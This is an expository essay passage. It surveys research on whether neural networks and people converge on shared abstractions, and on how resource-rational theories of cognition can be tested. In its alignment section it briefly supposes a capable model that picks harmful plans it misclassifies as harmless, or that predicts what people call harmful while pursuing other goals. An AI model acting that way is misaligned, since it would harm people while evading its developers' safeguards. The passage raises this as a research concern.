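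## Whether different learners reach the same abstractions

Two learners can make the same predictions from different representations, as with the burger eaters. But if the environment and a learner's limits shape its representations, learners that share both should end up with similar representations. The three main versions of this claim differ in how much the learners have to share.

### Three hypotheses

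John Wentworth, an AI alignment researcher, proposed the natural abstraction hypothesis. *Abstractions are not Natural*, a critical essay, describes it as the claim that some low-dimensional summaries of the world are so useful for prediction that a wide variety of cognitive systems should converge on them. On this view, learners with different goals and designs should still reach the same abstractions, because agreement comes mainly from the world.

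*The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Huh, Cheung and colleagues, 2024) argues that neural networks with different objectives and different kinds of data are converging on a shared statistical model of reality. Their representations should become more similar as the networks grow and learn more tasks. The name comes from Plato's allegory of prisoners in a cave who see only the shadows of things outside, with images and text as the shadows.

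The convergent abstraction hypothesis, which dates from May 2026, is more modest and is modelled on convergent evolution. Dolphins and sharks have similar bodies because both have to swim fast, but an octopus hunts in the same sea and looks nothing like either, partly because its ancestors had no backbone. Likewise, learners should reach similar abstractions when their data, the pressures on them and their basic design are similar, and may diverge when any of these differs.

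If two current networks reach the same abstractions, that result fits all three hypotheses. To distinguish between the hypotheses, researchers need learners that differ in their goals, data or design.

### Information relevant at a distance

Wentworth's argument starts from the observation that few details of a system matter far away from it. A litre of air contains about 2.5 × 10²² molecules, and a full description needs six numbers for each, three for position and three for velocity. But constant collisions scramble these details, so someone predicting how the air will affect a thermometer across the room needs only a few numbers, such as its temperature and pressure.

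The information bottleneck requires choosing a variable $Y$ that the representation should preserve. Wentworth in effect takes $Y$ to be everything far away. If the same few numbers are relevant to nearly everything at a distance, agents with very different interests should all want them.

His later work makes this more precise. A summary $\Lambda$ of two parts of the world, $X_1$ and $X_2$, is a "natural latent" if it approximately satisfies

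$$P(X_1, X_2 \mid \Lambda) = P(X_1 \mid \Lambda)\,P(X_2 \mid \Lambda), \qquad H(\Lambda \mid X_1) = H(\Lambda \mid X_2) = 0.$$

The first condition means that once we know $\Lambda$, neither part helps us predict the other. The second means that we can recover $\Lambda$ from either part alone. For example, suppose the parts are two batches of 1,000 flips of the same coin, whose bias is unknown. Once we know the bias, the first batch doesn't help us predict the second, and we can estimate the bias from either batch to within about three percentage points. Two people who each saw a different batch could therefore arrive at nearly the same summary.

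But what counts as far away depends partly on the learner. A smoke particle is small enough for molecular collisions to move it visibly, so someone predicting its path would need to know more than the temperature. The argument also assumes the learner has a use for distant information. A system like MuZero, which learns only what bears on its reward, might have no use for it.

### When agents with different goals want the same information

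The essay *Natural Abstraction* works out when agents with different goals would choose to keep the same information. An agent sees the state of the world $x$, writes itself one of $n$ possible notes, $f(x)$, and later acts on the note alone. For an agent with utility $u$, the value of a way of writing notes is

$$V_u(f) = \max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}\big[u\big(x, \pi(f(x))\big)\big],$$

where $\pi$ is the rule that turns notes into actions. Agents share an abstraction, in this limited sense, if they prefer the same $f$.

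If agents can have any goals, they agree on very little about which abstractions are better. A theorem of the statistician David Blackwell implies that every agent finds $f$ at least as good as $g$ only if someone holding $f$'s note could work out $g$'s, perhaps after adding some noise. The gamblers who bet on a die would both be happy with a note of the exact number. If the note can take only two values, one gambler wants it to record odd or even and the other wants high or low. A note with more bits can still be useless to one of them. Recording whether the roll was 1–2, 3–4 or 5–6 takes 1.58 bits but doesn't help the gambler who bet on odd or even.

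Agents with different goals can reach the same abstractions when they have to pursue those goals in the same world. Suppose several agents want different things from a storeroom, but all of them have to get in first. The storeroom has two locks, and opening either one is enough. Each night a guard randomly sets the first lock to one of four codes and the second to one of five. Each agent sees both codes, writes a note, and later makes one attempt to get in. The first lock jams 1% of the time.

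| Number of possible notes | Success if the note is about the first lock | Success if the note is about the second lock |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 99% | 80% |
| 5 | 99% | 100% |

Every agent with four possible notes should record the first code, and every agent with five should record the second. The two codes are independent, so an agent with four possible notes and an agent with five keep unrelated information, although their capacities are nearly equal. The essay's own example has the same structure. In another of its examples, all agents agree when they have four possible notes, disagree when they have between five and 13, and agree again at 14.

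The result assumes that each agent makes the best possible use of its note and that computation takes no effort. It also treats states and actions as plain lists, without distance, time or degrees of similarity, so it can't represent information as "far away". It shows that agents with different goals can want the same abstraction, and that capacity can change which one they want, but it doesn't show how often real environments are like the storeroom.

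### Why images and text might give the same representation

Huh and colleagues expect capacity to matter less in the long run, since an agent with 20 possible notes could record both codes. They suggest three reasons why learners may come to share representations. Fewer representations work for many tasks than for one, larger networks are more likely to be able to reach the best representation, and a bias towards simplicity steers them away from needlessly complicated ones.

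They also prove that agreement occurs in an idealised world. Some networks learn by telling apart things that occur together from things that don't. In such a network, the similarity between the representations of $a$ and $b$ approaches, up to a constant, their pointwise mutual information:

$$\log_2 \frac{P(a,b)}{P(a)\,P(b)}.$$

If 10% of scenes contain a beach, 10% contain the sea and 4% contain both, the two occur together four times as often as chance would predict, which is a pointwise mutual information of 2 bits. If each thing has exactly one picture and one word, the words occur together as often as the pictures do, so a network trained only on words learns the same similarities as one trained only on pictures.

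Real pictures and words don't match one to one. A caption leaves out most of what is in a photograph, and Huh and colleagues concede that no picture conveys "I believe in the freedom of speech". They suggest that agreement may therefore be limited by how much information the two sources share. In the favourable case of colours, they found that a model arranges them in roughly the same way whether it learns which ones occur together in images or in text, and that both arrangements resemble human colour perception.

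### How to measure agreement

Two networks have different dimensions, so comparing their activations number by number is meaningless. Researchers instead compare which inputs each network treats as similar. Huh and colleagues used the average overlap between nearest neighbours,

$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \frac{\big|N_k^{A}(i) \cap N_k^{B}(i)\big|}{k},$$

where $N_k^{A}(i)$ is the set of $k$ inputs closest to input $i$ in network $A$. To compare a vision model with a language model, they gave the first a set of pictures and the second the captions. If three of a picture's ten nearest neighbours are also among the ten nearest for its caption, that pair scores 0.3. Unrelated networks would average $k/(n-1)$, or about 0.01 for ten neighbours among 1,024 pairs.

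Other measures use all the inputs at once. Representational similarity analysis (RSA) measures the distance between each network's representations of every pair of inputs, then correlates the two networks' distances. Centred kernel alignment (CKA) mostly compares the main directions in which each network's representations of the inputs vary.

*Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Gröger, Wen and Brbić, 2026) showed that network size can inflate these scores, especially CKA. For random representations with $d$ dimensions and $n$ inputs, standard CKA is about $d/(n+d)$. With 1,024 inputs, two unrelated networks would score about 0.09 if they had 100 dimensions and about 0.8 if they had 4,000. Depth can also inflate scores, because researchers usually compare every layer of one network with every layer of the other and report the best match, and deeper networks give them more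 pairs to choose from.

Gröger and colleagues corrected for both effects by shuffling the pairs many times, repeating the whole comparison each time, and setting the zero point near the top of the shuffled scores. Most of the apparent convergence on the global measures then disappeared. Vision and language models still matched in which inputs were neighbours, but not in how far apart those neighbours were.

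### What the networks have in common

In the 2024 study, Huh and colleagues compared 78 vision models and found that those that did well on a range of visual tasks were more alike than those that did badly. They then compared vision models with language models on captioned pictures from Wikipedia. This test used five vision models and 11 language models, according to Quanta Magazine's *Distinct AI Models Seem To Converge On How They Encode Reality* (2026). Better language models agreed more with the vision models, but the highest score was only 0.16 out of 1. Huh and colleagues left open whether the gap was due to noise or real disagreement.

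*Back into Plato's Cave* (Koepke, Zverev and colleagues, 2026) measures how much the nearest neighbours chosen by a vision model overlap with those chosen by a language model. With only 1,024 pictures, two networks may pick the same neighbour because there is nothing closer to choose. When Koepke and colleagues enlarged the collection to 15 million, the overlap among the ten nearest neighbours fell from 0.135 to 0.008. Pairs of vision models and pairs of language models still scored between 0.35 and 0.62 on the larger collections, so the size of the collection can't by itself explain the drop. The cross-modal score stayed stable only when the number of neighbours grew along with the collection.

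This pattern suggests that vision and language models agree on broad categories but arrange the items within them differently. For a photograph of a parked car, the nearest neighbour in a vision model may be a car in the same pose, while in a language model it may be a caption about the same make of car. Longer captions helped only up to 100 to 250 words, so missing detail in the text doesn't fully explain the difference.

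Another of the study's results fits this less well. On a standard set of labelled photographs, the RSA similarity between vision and language models was 51–58% of that between two vision models. It rose to 77–85% within single categories, even though that is where the fine detail should be.

Koepke and colleagues also tested 55 language models and found that agreement with vision had levelled off among recent models, at least when they ranked the models by reasoning and knowledge tests. Herbst, Roschmann and colleagues (2026) found in *Where Does Alignment Emerge and What Does It Mean?* that this depends on the captions. Across 21 language models, the correlation between agreement with vision and scores on MMLU, the knowledge test mentioned earlier, was 0.46 with the Wikipedia captions and 0.66 with careful human descriptions. It was still 0.59 when they cut those descriptions to a tenth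 of their length, so the quality of the captions seems to matter more than their length. Agreement with vision did not correlate significantly with scores on a test of arithmetic reasoning.

Herbst and colleagues also found that, on the better captions, separately trained vision and language models scored above 0.3. That was higher than CLIP, which was trained to match images with text, but well below the roughly 0.5 for two models of the same kind. The language models had 1,536 to 5,120 dimensions, but about 100 were enough to hold most of the agreement, so the shared part is fairly compact. These tests used only 1,024 pairs and ten neighbours, so they don't resolve the objection about fine detail.

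More direct evidence comes from changing a network's internal state. *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis in Jacobian-Space* (2026) finds, for each word, the direction in a network that most increases its tendency to produce that word. The directions in vision and language models mostly matched after a single rotation fitted on only some of the words. Adding a rotated direction from a text-only model to part of an image's representation in a vision–language model changed which object the vision–language model identified there. But a vision–language model has also learned from text, so this doesn't test two learners with entirely separate kinds of data.

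### Shared data and shared design

Networks with similar representations may have learned the structure of the world, or only the habits of the people who recorded it. People choose what to photograph and write about, so both photographs and text reflect human categories. Alexei Efros, one of Koepke's co-authors, told Quanta Magazine that the pictures and captions in the 2024 test were designed to contain very similar information.

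Materials science offers a case that depends less on human description. Imperial College London's *Imperial study finds AI models share a common "language" for materials* reports that seven independently trained models of materials arranged the chemical elements in the same periodic pattern. This agreement is hard to attribute to photographers' habits. But the models all had to solve much the same physical problem, so the convergent hypothesis predicts the result as well as the stronger hypotheses do.

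Design can also produce agreement before any learning. *Convergence Without Understanding* (2026) reports a CKA of 0.864 between untrained language models and 0.612 between trained ones. Because of how CKA behaves in wide networks, the untrained score may be weak evidence of meaningful similarity, but it shows that a high score needn't come from learning about the world. The trained models also agreed more on the problems they failed to reason through correctly, so similar representations of a question don't guarantee similar reasoning about it.

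Even learners with the same data and design can reach different abstractions. Some of the transformers trained on Markov chains learned different strategies, although they differed only in their random starting weights.

### The sceptics' case and the replies

*Abstractions are not Natural* argues that learners reach the same abstractions only if they have similar senses, environments, constraints and goals. In one example, players can flip any square on a 6 × 6 grid between black and white. One player scores for black squares in the top half and white ones in the bottom half. With plenty of memory, she could store a separate instruction for each of the 36 squares, but if her program has to be short, she needs the abstractions "top half" and "bottom half".

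A second player has the same senses and the same limit on program length, but scores for black squares in the central 4 × 4 block and white squares around the rim. He needs the abstractions "centre" and "rim". Half of the central block lies in the top half of the grid, so knowing whether a square is in the top or bottom half doesn't help predict whether it is in the centre. The two players' abstractions therefore have zero mutual information, even though the players differ only in their goals.

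In the discussion below the essay, one defender accepted that learners need mostly the same environment, but said that their goals and constraints can differ as long as they call for general-purpose abilities. Very different senses matter less for capable learners, the defender argued, since people can't see radio waves but came to use the concept anyway. Narrow or weak agents may use only some of the natural abstractions, and an agent could do without them, but it would need vastly more data or computation. Another defender imagined both players on the same board, where each would have to predict the other's moves and so would have a reason to learn all four abstractions.

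These replies largely answer the grid example, since neither player needs general abilities. They also make the hypothesis harder to test, because if two learners disagree, defenders can say that one wasn't general enough. One defender suggested a more definite prediction, that the natural abstractions in an environment form a discrete set and capable agents won't use a continuum of alternatives. Neighbour overlap and CKA don't test this, because two networks can score well on either measure without having any discrete concepts.

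The abstractions an image classifier learns can depend heavily on its design. Classifiers mostly agree with people about ordinary photographs, but a change too faint for people to notice can make a classifier label an apple as a toaster. In 2024, Stanislav Fort and Balaji Lakshminarayanan gave classifiers several resolutions of each picture at once. This made the classifiers much harder to fool, and the changes that still fooled them tended to make sense to people, such as adding a dark outline that made a cloud look more like a mountain. The data therefore allowed a more human-like abstraction that classifiers with the usual design didn't learn.

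### What alignment researchers hope for

AI alignment researchers, who try to make AI systems do what people intend, have two main reasons to care whether models form the same concepts as people. First, if the concepts match, researchers could examine a model's internal representations to find out, for example, whether it predicts that a plan will injure someone. Methods that work on one model might then also work on its successors. Second, human values are very hard to write down. If a capable model forms roughly the human concept of harm just by learning about the world, developers could refer to that concept instead of defining it.

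The evidence partly supports the idea that different learners reach the same abstractions. Some directions in representation space carry over between models after a simple rotation, and researchers have translated sentence representations from one language model to another. But comparisons between vision and language models mostly concern things people can photograph or caption, and Koepke and colleagues found only coarse agreement. None of these studies tests whether models and people share a concept like harm or honesty.

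The second hope requires much closer agreement. If a model's concept of harm matches the human one for 99% of a million possible plans, the two still differ on 10,000. A system that searches for the plan with the best results and the least apparent harm may well choose one of these, because a harmful plan that the model classifies as harmless avoids the penalty. The similarity scores measure average agreement on ordinary cases, so they provide little information about such plans.

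A model could also represent a value without acting on it. It could accurately predict what people would call harmful and still pursue other goals, so developers would have to find the concept and then connect it to the model's choices.

How long any agreement between human and model concepts would last depends on which hypothesis is true. If the concept of harm is natural in Wentworth's sense, it should survive a change of training method in a sufficiently capable model. If it is only convergent, it depends on human-written data and current training pressures, so developers who added a lot of training that rewards results would have to check again whether the model's concept still matched the human one.

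## How an account of optimal compression could be shown wrong

When two learners form different abstractions, a defender of natural abstractions can reply that one of them wasn't general enough. Resource-rational theorists have even more room to accommodate awkward results, because whether a behaviour is optimal depends on a goal, a cost and an environment, and the theorist often chooses all three. Icard accepts that a behaviour is optimal only relative to the agent's limits and to what it means for things to go well for the agent. He lists five things that "going well" could mean, including success at a task the experimenter sets, evolutionary fitness and pleasure.

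### One behaviour with several optimal explanations

Suppose someone glances at a patch of dots and says whether most are red or blue, which is equally likely. She earns 10 cents for each correct answer and is right 80% of the time. One theorist assumes that attention costs her 5 cents per bit. Being right a fraction $q$ of the time takes at least $1 - H_b(q)$ bits, as in the coin problem, so she should maximise

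$$10q - 5\,\big(1 - H_b(q)\big).$$

The best $q$ satisfies $10 = 5\log_2\frac{q}{1-q}$, which gives 80%. Another theorist ignores bits and assumes that effort costs $16.7\,(q-0.5)^2$ cents, growing with the square of accuracy above chance. The best $q$ is again 80%.

| Assumed cost | Best accuracy at 5 cents | At 10 cents | At 20 cents |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 cents per bit | 67% | 80% | 94% |
| Square of accuracy above chance | 65% | 80% | 100% |

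Results at 10 cents can't distinguish the theories, and results at 5 cents would barely distinguish them. A third theorist could leave out the attention cost. Under the choice rule called softmax, people choose better options more often but not always, and Icard derives this rule both from a cost on information and from random fluctuations in how much a person values each option.

Knowing an agent's information costs doesn't help much without knowing the agent's goal. At 5 cents per bit, the optimal accuracy is 60% for someone who values a correct answer at 2.9 cents and 99% for someone who values it at 33 cents. *Predicting Choice from Information Costs* (2022) presents a general "impossibility result" for an analyst who knows an agent's costs but nothing about her utility.

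A change in the assumed goal can also offset a change in the assumed environment, leaving the predictions the same. Suppose someone throwing a ball aims at three quarters of the distance she sees plus a quarter of the usual distance, minus a safety margin if overshooting is worse than falling short. One theorist assumes that targets are usually 8 metres away and that she leaves no margin. Another assumes 10 metres and a margin of half a metre. Both predict that she will aim at 9.5 metres when the target looks 10 metres away, and their predictions match at every other distance too.

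*Inverse decision-making using neural amortized Bayesian actors* (2024) found much the same problem in a more realistic model, where expecting near targets and disliking overshooting were hard to tell apart. It attributes this to the model rather than the fitting method. In the simplified example, recording the distances she has practised at would help, but watching more throws wouldn't.

### Behaviour that no information cost can explain

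Some choices are inconsistent with every possible cost of information. In *Revealed Preference, Rational Inattention, and Costly Information Acquisition*, Caplin and Dean (2015) give a two-part test for whether mistakes could result from optimal but costly learning when the rewards are known.

Optimal compression requires people to make the best use of what they have learned. Someone who is right only 40% of the time on a two-choice task about dots fails this requirement, because she could reverse all her answers and be right 60% of the time. Optimal compression also requires that people couldn't gain by swapping their attention between tasks. Suppose someone is right 80% of the time when a correct answer earns 10 cents and 70% of the time when it earns 20 cents. She earns an average of 8 + 14 = 22 cents from one answer of each kind. If she swapped her attention, she would earn 7 + 16 = 23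 cents for the same total effort, so she fails this requirement however much effort each level of accuracy takes.

According to *Unifying Revealed Preference and Revealed Rational Inattention* (2021), these conditions are necessary and sufficient. So any set of choices that satisfies them is optimal under some cost of information, even if people made those choices for other reasons. In a 2014 working paper with the same title, Caplin and Dean reported that people in simple experiments did adjust their attention to incentives as the theory requires. That result rules out some kinds of irrationality but only weakly supports any particular cost, such as a cost per bit.

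### The commentaries and the reply

In a commentary published with Lieder and Griffiths's 2020 article, the psychologist Dobromir Rahnev argued that a researcher who keeps trying different constraints will usually find some that make behaviour look nearly rational. For example, people tend to give too little weight to probabilities they are told. They may represent the probabilities in a distorted form but use them optimally, or represent them fairly well but use them poorly. Rahnev wrote that to show people are rational, researchers need models specified in advance with no free parameters, which in this example would mean fixing each person's distortion beforehand. He noted that very few papers test such models.

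Christopher Bates, Chris Sims and Robert Jacobs objected that theorists invoke a different scarce resource for each topic, such as time for decisions and storage for memory. They proposed using one limit for every topic, the number of bits a mental process can transmit. Lieder and Griffiths replied that time and memory are different limits, and that their method already requires evidence for any constraint. But they also said that the method adds two degrees of freedom (the available resources and their costs) to the three that rational models already had (prior beliefs, data and utility).

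Eric Mandelbaum and colleagues described cases in which people seem to update in the wrong direction, which a shortage of resources doesn't obviously explain. In a 1975 study, people who believed that Jesus was the son of God read an invented news report claiming that ancient letters showed the Bible was a fraud. Those who disbelieved the report kept their views, while those who accepted it became more convinced that Jesus was divine. In the size–weight illusion, the smaller of two equally heavy objects feels heavier. In one version, a 250-gram box felt heavier when people lifted it alone than when they lifted it together with two 30-gram boxes of the same size.

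Lieder and Griffiths answer that a simple Bayesian model can produce this illusion. In their model, people estimate an object's volume and density, adjust both towards typical values, and multiply the adjusted estimates.

| Typical volume and density | One box feels like | Three boxes feel like |
|---|---|---|
| 2.5 boxes, 120 grams per box | 324 grams | 307 grams |
| 2 boxes, 175 grams per box | 319 grams | 348 grams |

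Only the first row produces the illusion, although the typical values in both rows lie between those of the single box and the stack, as Lieder and Griffiths suppose. Their reply therefore shows that the illusion is compatible with Bayesian inference, but explaining it would require evidence about the volumes and densities people expect.

Lieder and Griffiths cite several published rational models of belief polarisation in their reply. In one kind, people decide that a report of contrary evidence came from an unreliable source. Mandelbaum and colleagues had already objected to this explanation because it doesn't fit people who accepted the report, and the reply doesn't address their objection.

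Lieder and Griffiths also argue that a few errors can't refute resource rationality, because it concerns average performance in the environment a mechanism has adapted to. They suggest that people find ten-digit numbers hard to memorise because memory evolved for problems such as navigation and social life. This is plausible, but nobody can measure how often those problems arose, so a theorist could use the same defence for almost any failure.

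More broadly, they reply that they assume optimality in order to generate hypotheses about mental processes, and don't claim that people are resource-rational. The method's successes show that the assumption is useful, not that it is true. They also concede that researchers may tend to leave failed analyses unpublished, but say they have seen no evidence of this. This seems a reasonable defence of a research method. But the claim that minds compress *because* their resources are limited is a claim about minds, so it needs stronger evidence than a model that fits.

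### Optimising the representation as well

Many resource-rational analyses take a person's representation of a problem as fixed and optimise only the procedure for solving it. Davis argues in *Rational representations of uncertainty* that theorists should optimise the two together, because the best choice of each depends on the other.

His example is predicting a shopper's next step. An observer could memorise the routes that shoppers usually take. Each prediction is then a single lookup, but the routes take a lot of storage and are of little use in another shop. Or she could represent the shopper's goals, which carry over to other shops but take more work to use. She can predict exactly from goals by considering every combination of them. Or she can predict by sampling, where she imagines random shoppers until one takes the route she has just seen, then notes that shopper's next step.

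Suppose each goal has ten possible values and each imagined shopper takes five steps. The table gives roughly how many operations it takes to compute one exact probability or draw one sample.

| Number of goals | Exact calculation | One sample, 1-in-100 route | One sample, 1-in-100,000 route |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1,000 | 800 | 800,000 |
| 6 | 1,000,000 | 1,100 | 1,100,000 |

Sampling takes far less work than exact calculation when there are six goals and the route is fairly common, but exact calculation takes far less when there are three goals and the route is rare. A theorist who assumes in advance that people sample, or that they represent six goals, may therefore optimize a poor strategy.

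This objection is especially relevant to claims about compression, because they concern the form of a representation. Davis's proposal could explain that form instead of assuming it. It also gives the theorist more choices to make, because memory, the effort of learning and the range of future tasks all affect which representation is best.

### When nobody can find the optimum

Optimising over more possibilities also makes it harder to find the best mechanism. That search may be intractable, meaning that the computation grows far too quickly as the problem gets larger. Davis notes that for many common kinds of statistical inference, no efficient method can guarantee even an approximate answer of a given accuracy. Drawing a fair sample from one's beliefs can also take as much work as calculating them exactly. This affects the analysis of probability matching in the first section, which assumed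 that each sample takes a fixed time.

Gigerenzer's objection to optimising and the regress that arises from choosing a simplification before planning both concern what a person could work out. Lieder and Griffiths leave that work to evolution and learning. They add that these processes are also limited, so we should not expect people's heuristics to be perfectly resource-rational.

That answer leaves a difficulty for testing. If a theorist can't find the optimum either, a mismatch between people and the model may mean only that she has found the wrong solution. She can avoid this problem by using tasks simple enough to check every strategy, but success on them is weaker evidence about everyday thinking. She can also test the weaker claim that people do better than some specified alternatives with the same resources, which doesn't require knowing the optimum.

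### Why start from the more rational model

*A Topological Learning Theoretic Justification for Bounded Rational Analysis* (Fleig-Goldstein, 2026) defends starting with a model in which people are fully rational, even if people aren't, because such models are easier to refute. Fleig-Goldstein compares this to asking whether all ravens are black. A researcher who says "yes" until she sees a raven of another colour will end up with the right answer either way, while one who always says "no" will never discover that all ravens are black, if they are.

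His argument about minds uses a series of hypotheses, each of which adds a constraint:

1. People can't perceive everything, but they draw perfect Bayesian inferences from what they do perceive.
2. They also have finite memory, so they approximate those inferences.
3. They can also draw only a limited number of samples.
4. They also draw fewer samples than they could.

If the second hypothesis is true, no experiment will ever refute the third, because the mistakes that would reveal a sampling limit might still appear in a harder task. If the third is true, some hard enough task will eventually refute the second. A researcher who adds a constraint only when the data require it will therefore eventually reach the true hypothesis and keep it. A researcher who assumes extra constraints from the start may never discover that they are unnecessary, or may give up a true hypothesis and have to return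 to it later.

The argument supports a sensible order for trying constraints, but its guarantee sets no limit on how long success may take. The guarantee also covers only nested lists of constraints, so it gives no reason to try a memory limit before an energy limit. Finally, the argument assumes that some behaviour strictly rules out a hypothesis, but in a real experiment a wrong answer may just be a slip.

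Fleig-Goldstein makes resource rationality unfalsifiable. He counts any psychological factor that impairs performance as a constraint, including the tendency to draw too few samples, which most people would call a failure to use resources well. Everyone is then resource-rational by definition, and only claims about particular constraints can be shown wrong.

Howes, Lewis and Vera (2009) argued in *Rational Adaptation Under Task and Processing Constraints* that assuming rational adaptation makes theories of the mind's fixed structure more predictive. Howes, Lewis and Singh later described the assumed limits as part of the theory under test. On this view, the claim that people compress optimally can't be tested until someone specifies which limit makes them compress.

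### What makes a test strong

The most direct remedy is to measure the cost or limit separately from the behaviour it is meant to explain. In a commentary on Lieder and Griffiths's article, Jordan Theriault and colleagues recommended measurable resources, such as the energy neurons use for signalling. In another, Vikranth Bejjanki and Richard Aslin suggested studying children, whose changing limits researchers can estimate and track. Measuring the environment also helps, as it did in Laughlin's study of the fly.

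If nobody can measure the cost, researchers can estimate it from one task and use the same value in another. The theorist who assumed a price of 5 cents per bit in the dot task could next use four equally common colours and again pay 10 cents for a right answer. Her theory implies that each wrong answer is a quarter as likely as the right one, so people should be right 4/7 of the time, or 57%. An accuracy of 70% would count against her theory, and she couldn't change the price without spoiling the fit to the first task.

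A change in the environment can test the account just as severely. Suppose the theorist returns to two colours but makes red correct 80% of the time, and gives people enough practice to learn this. At 5 cents per bit, becoming more than 80% sure is never worth the cost. The account therefore predicts that people will stop looking at the dots and always answer "red". This prediction is risky because many people would probably keep looking.

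Reducing people's cognitive capacity is less informative if the only prediction is that performance will get worse. Almost any theory predicts, for example, that people will make more mistakes judging dots while remembering a number. The compression account makes a more specific prediction if some distinctions are more valuable than others. People should lose the least valuable distinctions first, even if those are the easiest to see. If they instead lose the hardest to see first, regardless of value, the account is wrong about that task. The theorist has to state the expected order before collecting the data, because afterwards she could adjust the assumed values to match the results.

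### What neural networks add

Experiments on neural networks avoid many of these difficulties because the researcher sets the width, the training data and the objective. She can double a network's width, change nothing else, and train many copies. She can also calculate some predictions before training, such as how rare two features must be for sharing a dimension to be worthwhile. Marty and colleagues came close to using a parameter measured in one task to predict results in another, since they measured each feature's complexity separately before the features competed.

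A failed prediction could mean that the theorist was wrong about the best solution or that training didn't find it, as happened with some of Elhage and colleagues' small networks. One way to tell is to build a network by hand with the predicted representation and compare its loss, including any penalties, with that of the trained network. If the hand-built network's loss is lower, training missed a better solution; if it is higher, the theorist was wrong about the optimum.

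Artificial networks can't show which resources a brain needs to save, because their designers choose what the networks save. Edge-like filters, for example, can result from limiting either a network's activity or its number of dimensions. To choose between these explanations of the visual cortex, researchers need to measure the cortex itself, such as how much energy its activity uses and whether its filters change when that energy is restricted.
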